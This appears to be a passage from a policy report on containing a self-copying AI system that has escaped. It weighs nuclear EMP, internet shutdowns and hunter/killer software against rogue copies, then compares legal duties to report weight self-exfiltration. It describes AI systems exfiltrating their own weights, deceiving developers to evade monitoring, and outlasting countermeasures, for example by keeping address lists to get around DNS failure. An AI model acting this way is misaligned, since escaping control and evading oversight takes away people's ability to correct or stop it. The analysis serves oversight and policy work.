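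The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. This creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover between them.

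Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and data centers are often similar structures. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so the attack might cut off people's power while leaving much of the AI system's hardware intact. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option.

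A second option is to shut down the internet. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows, but many of them are outside the United States. It could instead target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies of the records expired. People rely on these lookups, but an AI system could avoid them by keeping a list of numerical addresses.

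Physically disconnecting the internet would be more effective but far harder. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, although private links and satellites would remain.

In the growth model, an internet shutdown reduces the copying rate *g*, because copies can't easily reach new machines. It also reduces the removal rate *r*, because the people hunting for copies need the internet to find machines, contact owners and send patches. Overseers would gain only if copying slowed more than removal did. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety services and many industrial systems, and an AI system with enough computers in one country might be able to wait until it ended.

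Vermeer's third option is to send software after the copies. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread by itself and use up the computing power the AI system needs, lowering *K* in the model. The other version, a hunter/killer AI, would break into infected machines and delete the copies, raising *r*. It would have a large advantage because governments could give it whole data centers, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter/killer AI might itself be hard to control, and safety restrictions could make it too weak to defeat the rogue system.

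Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still speculative. That judgment seems right, since only these tools target the copies rather than shared infrastructure. All three options are for a situation in which nobody has prepared. Agreements with other countries before a crisis would allow many local responses, such as cutting power to particular data centers, with much less damage.

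Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested something close to a permanent version of the hunter/killer AI. He writes that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile models. In the growth model, a standing defense would have a great advantage because it could act while there were few copies.

In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted company and government networks. Defensive agents sent to delete copies of an AI system could cause similar disruption. Entering someone's computer without permission, even to clean it, is also a crime in most countries. Defensive agents could work legally on networks whose owners give permission, but those owners probably also install patches and check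 their logs. Copies could last longest on neglected machines, and removing them there would still require someone with legal authority to act.

### Duties to report an escape

Authorities can help only if they hear about an incident. Reporting rules differ in what they count as an incident, and for a self-copying system it matters most whether a developer must report a copy that has not yet hurt anybody.

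| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must the developer report a harmless escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | EU AI Office | Five days for exfiltration | Yes |
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Usually not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State of New York | 72 hours | Usually not |
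| US federal guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | No |

The Code of Practice is the clearest, because it lists the self-exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure sooner, within two days. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks, which suits cases where the number of copies becomes clear only gradually.

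OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, since it caused no deaths, injuries or other harm that the act clearly covers. The European Commission says the act covers cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

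Under *California SB 53* (2025), theft or self-exfiltration of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That could cover some escapes before anyone gets hurt, but a model that copied its weights through a badly configured server might not have deceived anyone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

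New York's law uses essentially the same definition. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the state opened a registration website for the largest developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met these states' threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet it.

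No US federal law clearly requires developers to report an unauthorized copy of an AI system. In October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process. Federal guidance published that month defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer points out that this definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. An unauthorized copy inside a data center would therefore qualify, but reporting it remains voluntary.

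If the number of copies doubles every three days, one copy becomes two in 72 hours, about three in five days and 32 in 15 days. A shorter reporting deadline therefore helps, but only after somebody has discovered the escape. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws. California may pass them to the federal government and state agencies, but the law's list of recipients does not include foreign governments or the cloud companies that could switch a copy off, so a developer could report on time without the people hosting the copies being told.

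GovAI, a research organization, recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training and internal use, and requiring developers to preserve specified data. It also proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early. This addresses a conflict, since a candid report could help someone sue the developer as much as it could help someone prevent the next escape. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could avoid responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

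These duties cover little of cases C and D, where an open-weight model runs on rented or hijacked GPUs or on a home computer. California encourages but does not require reports about models below its size threshold. A developer of a larger open-weight model may have a duty to report but no way of knowing what the copies are doing. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites the Toronto worm as a reason to create independent reporting for open models and agents. Such a system would have to rely on victims, machine owners and researchers, who are more likely than the developer to come across a copy.
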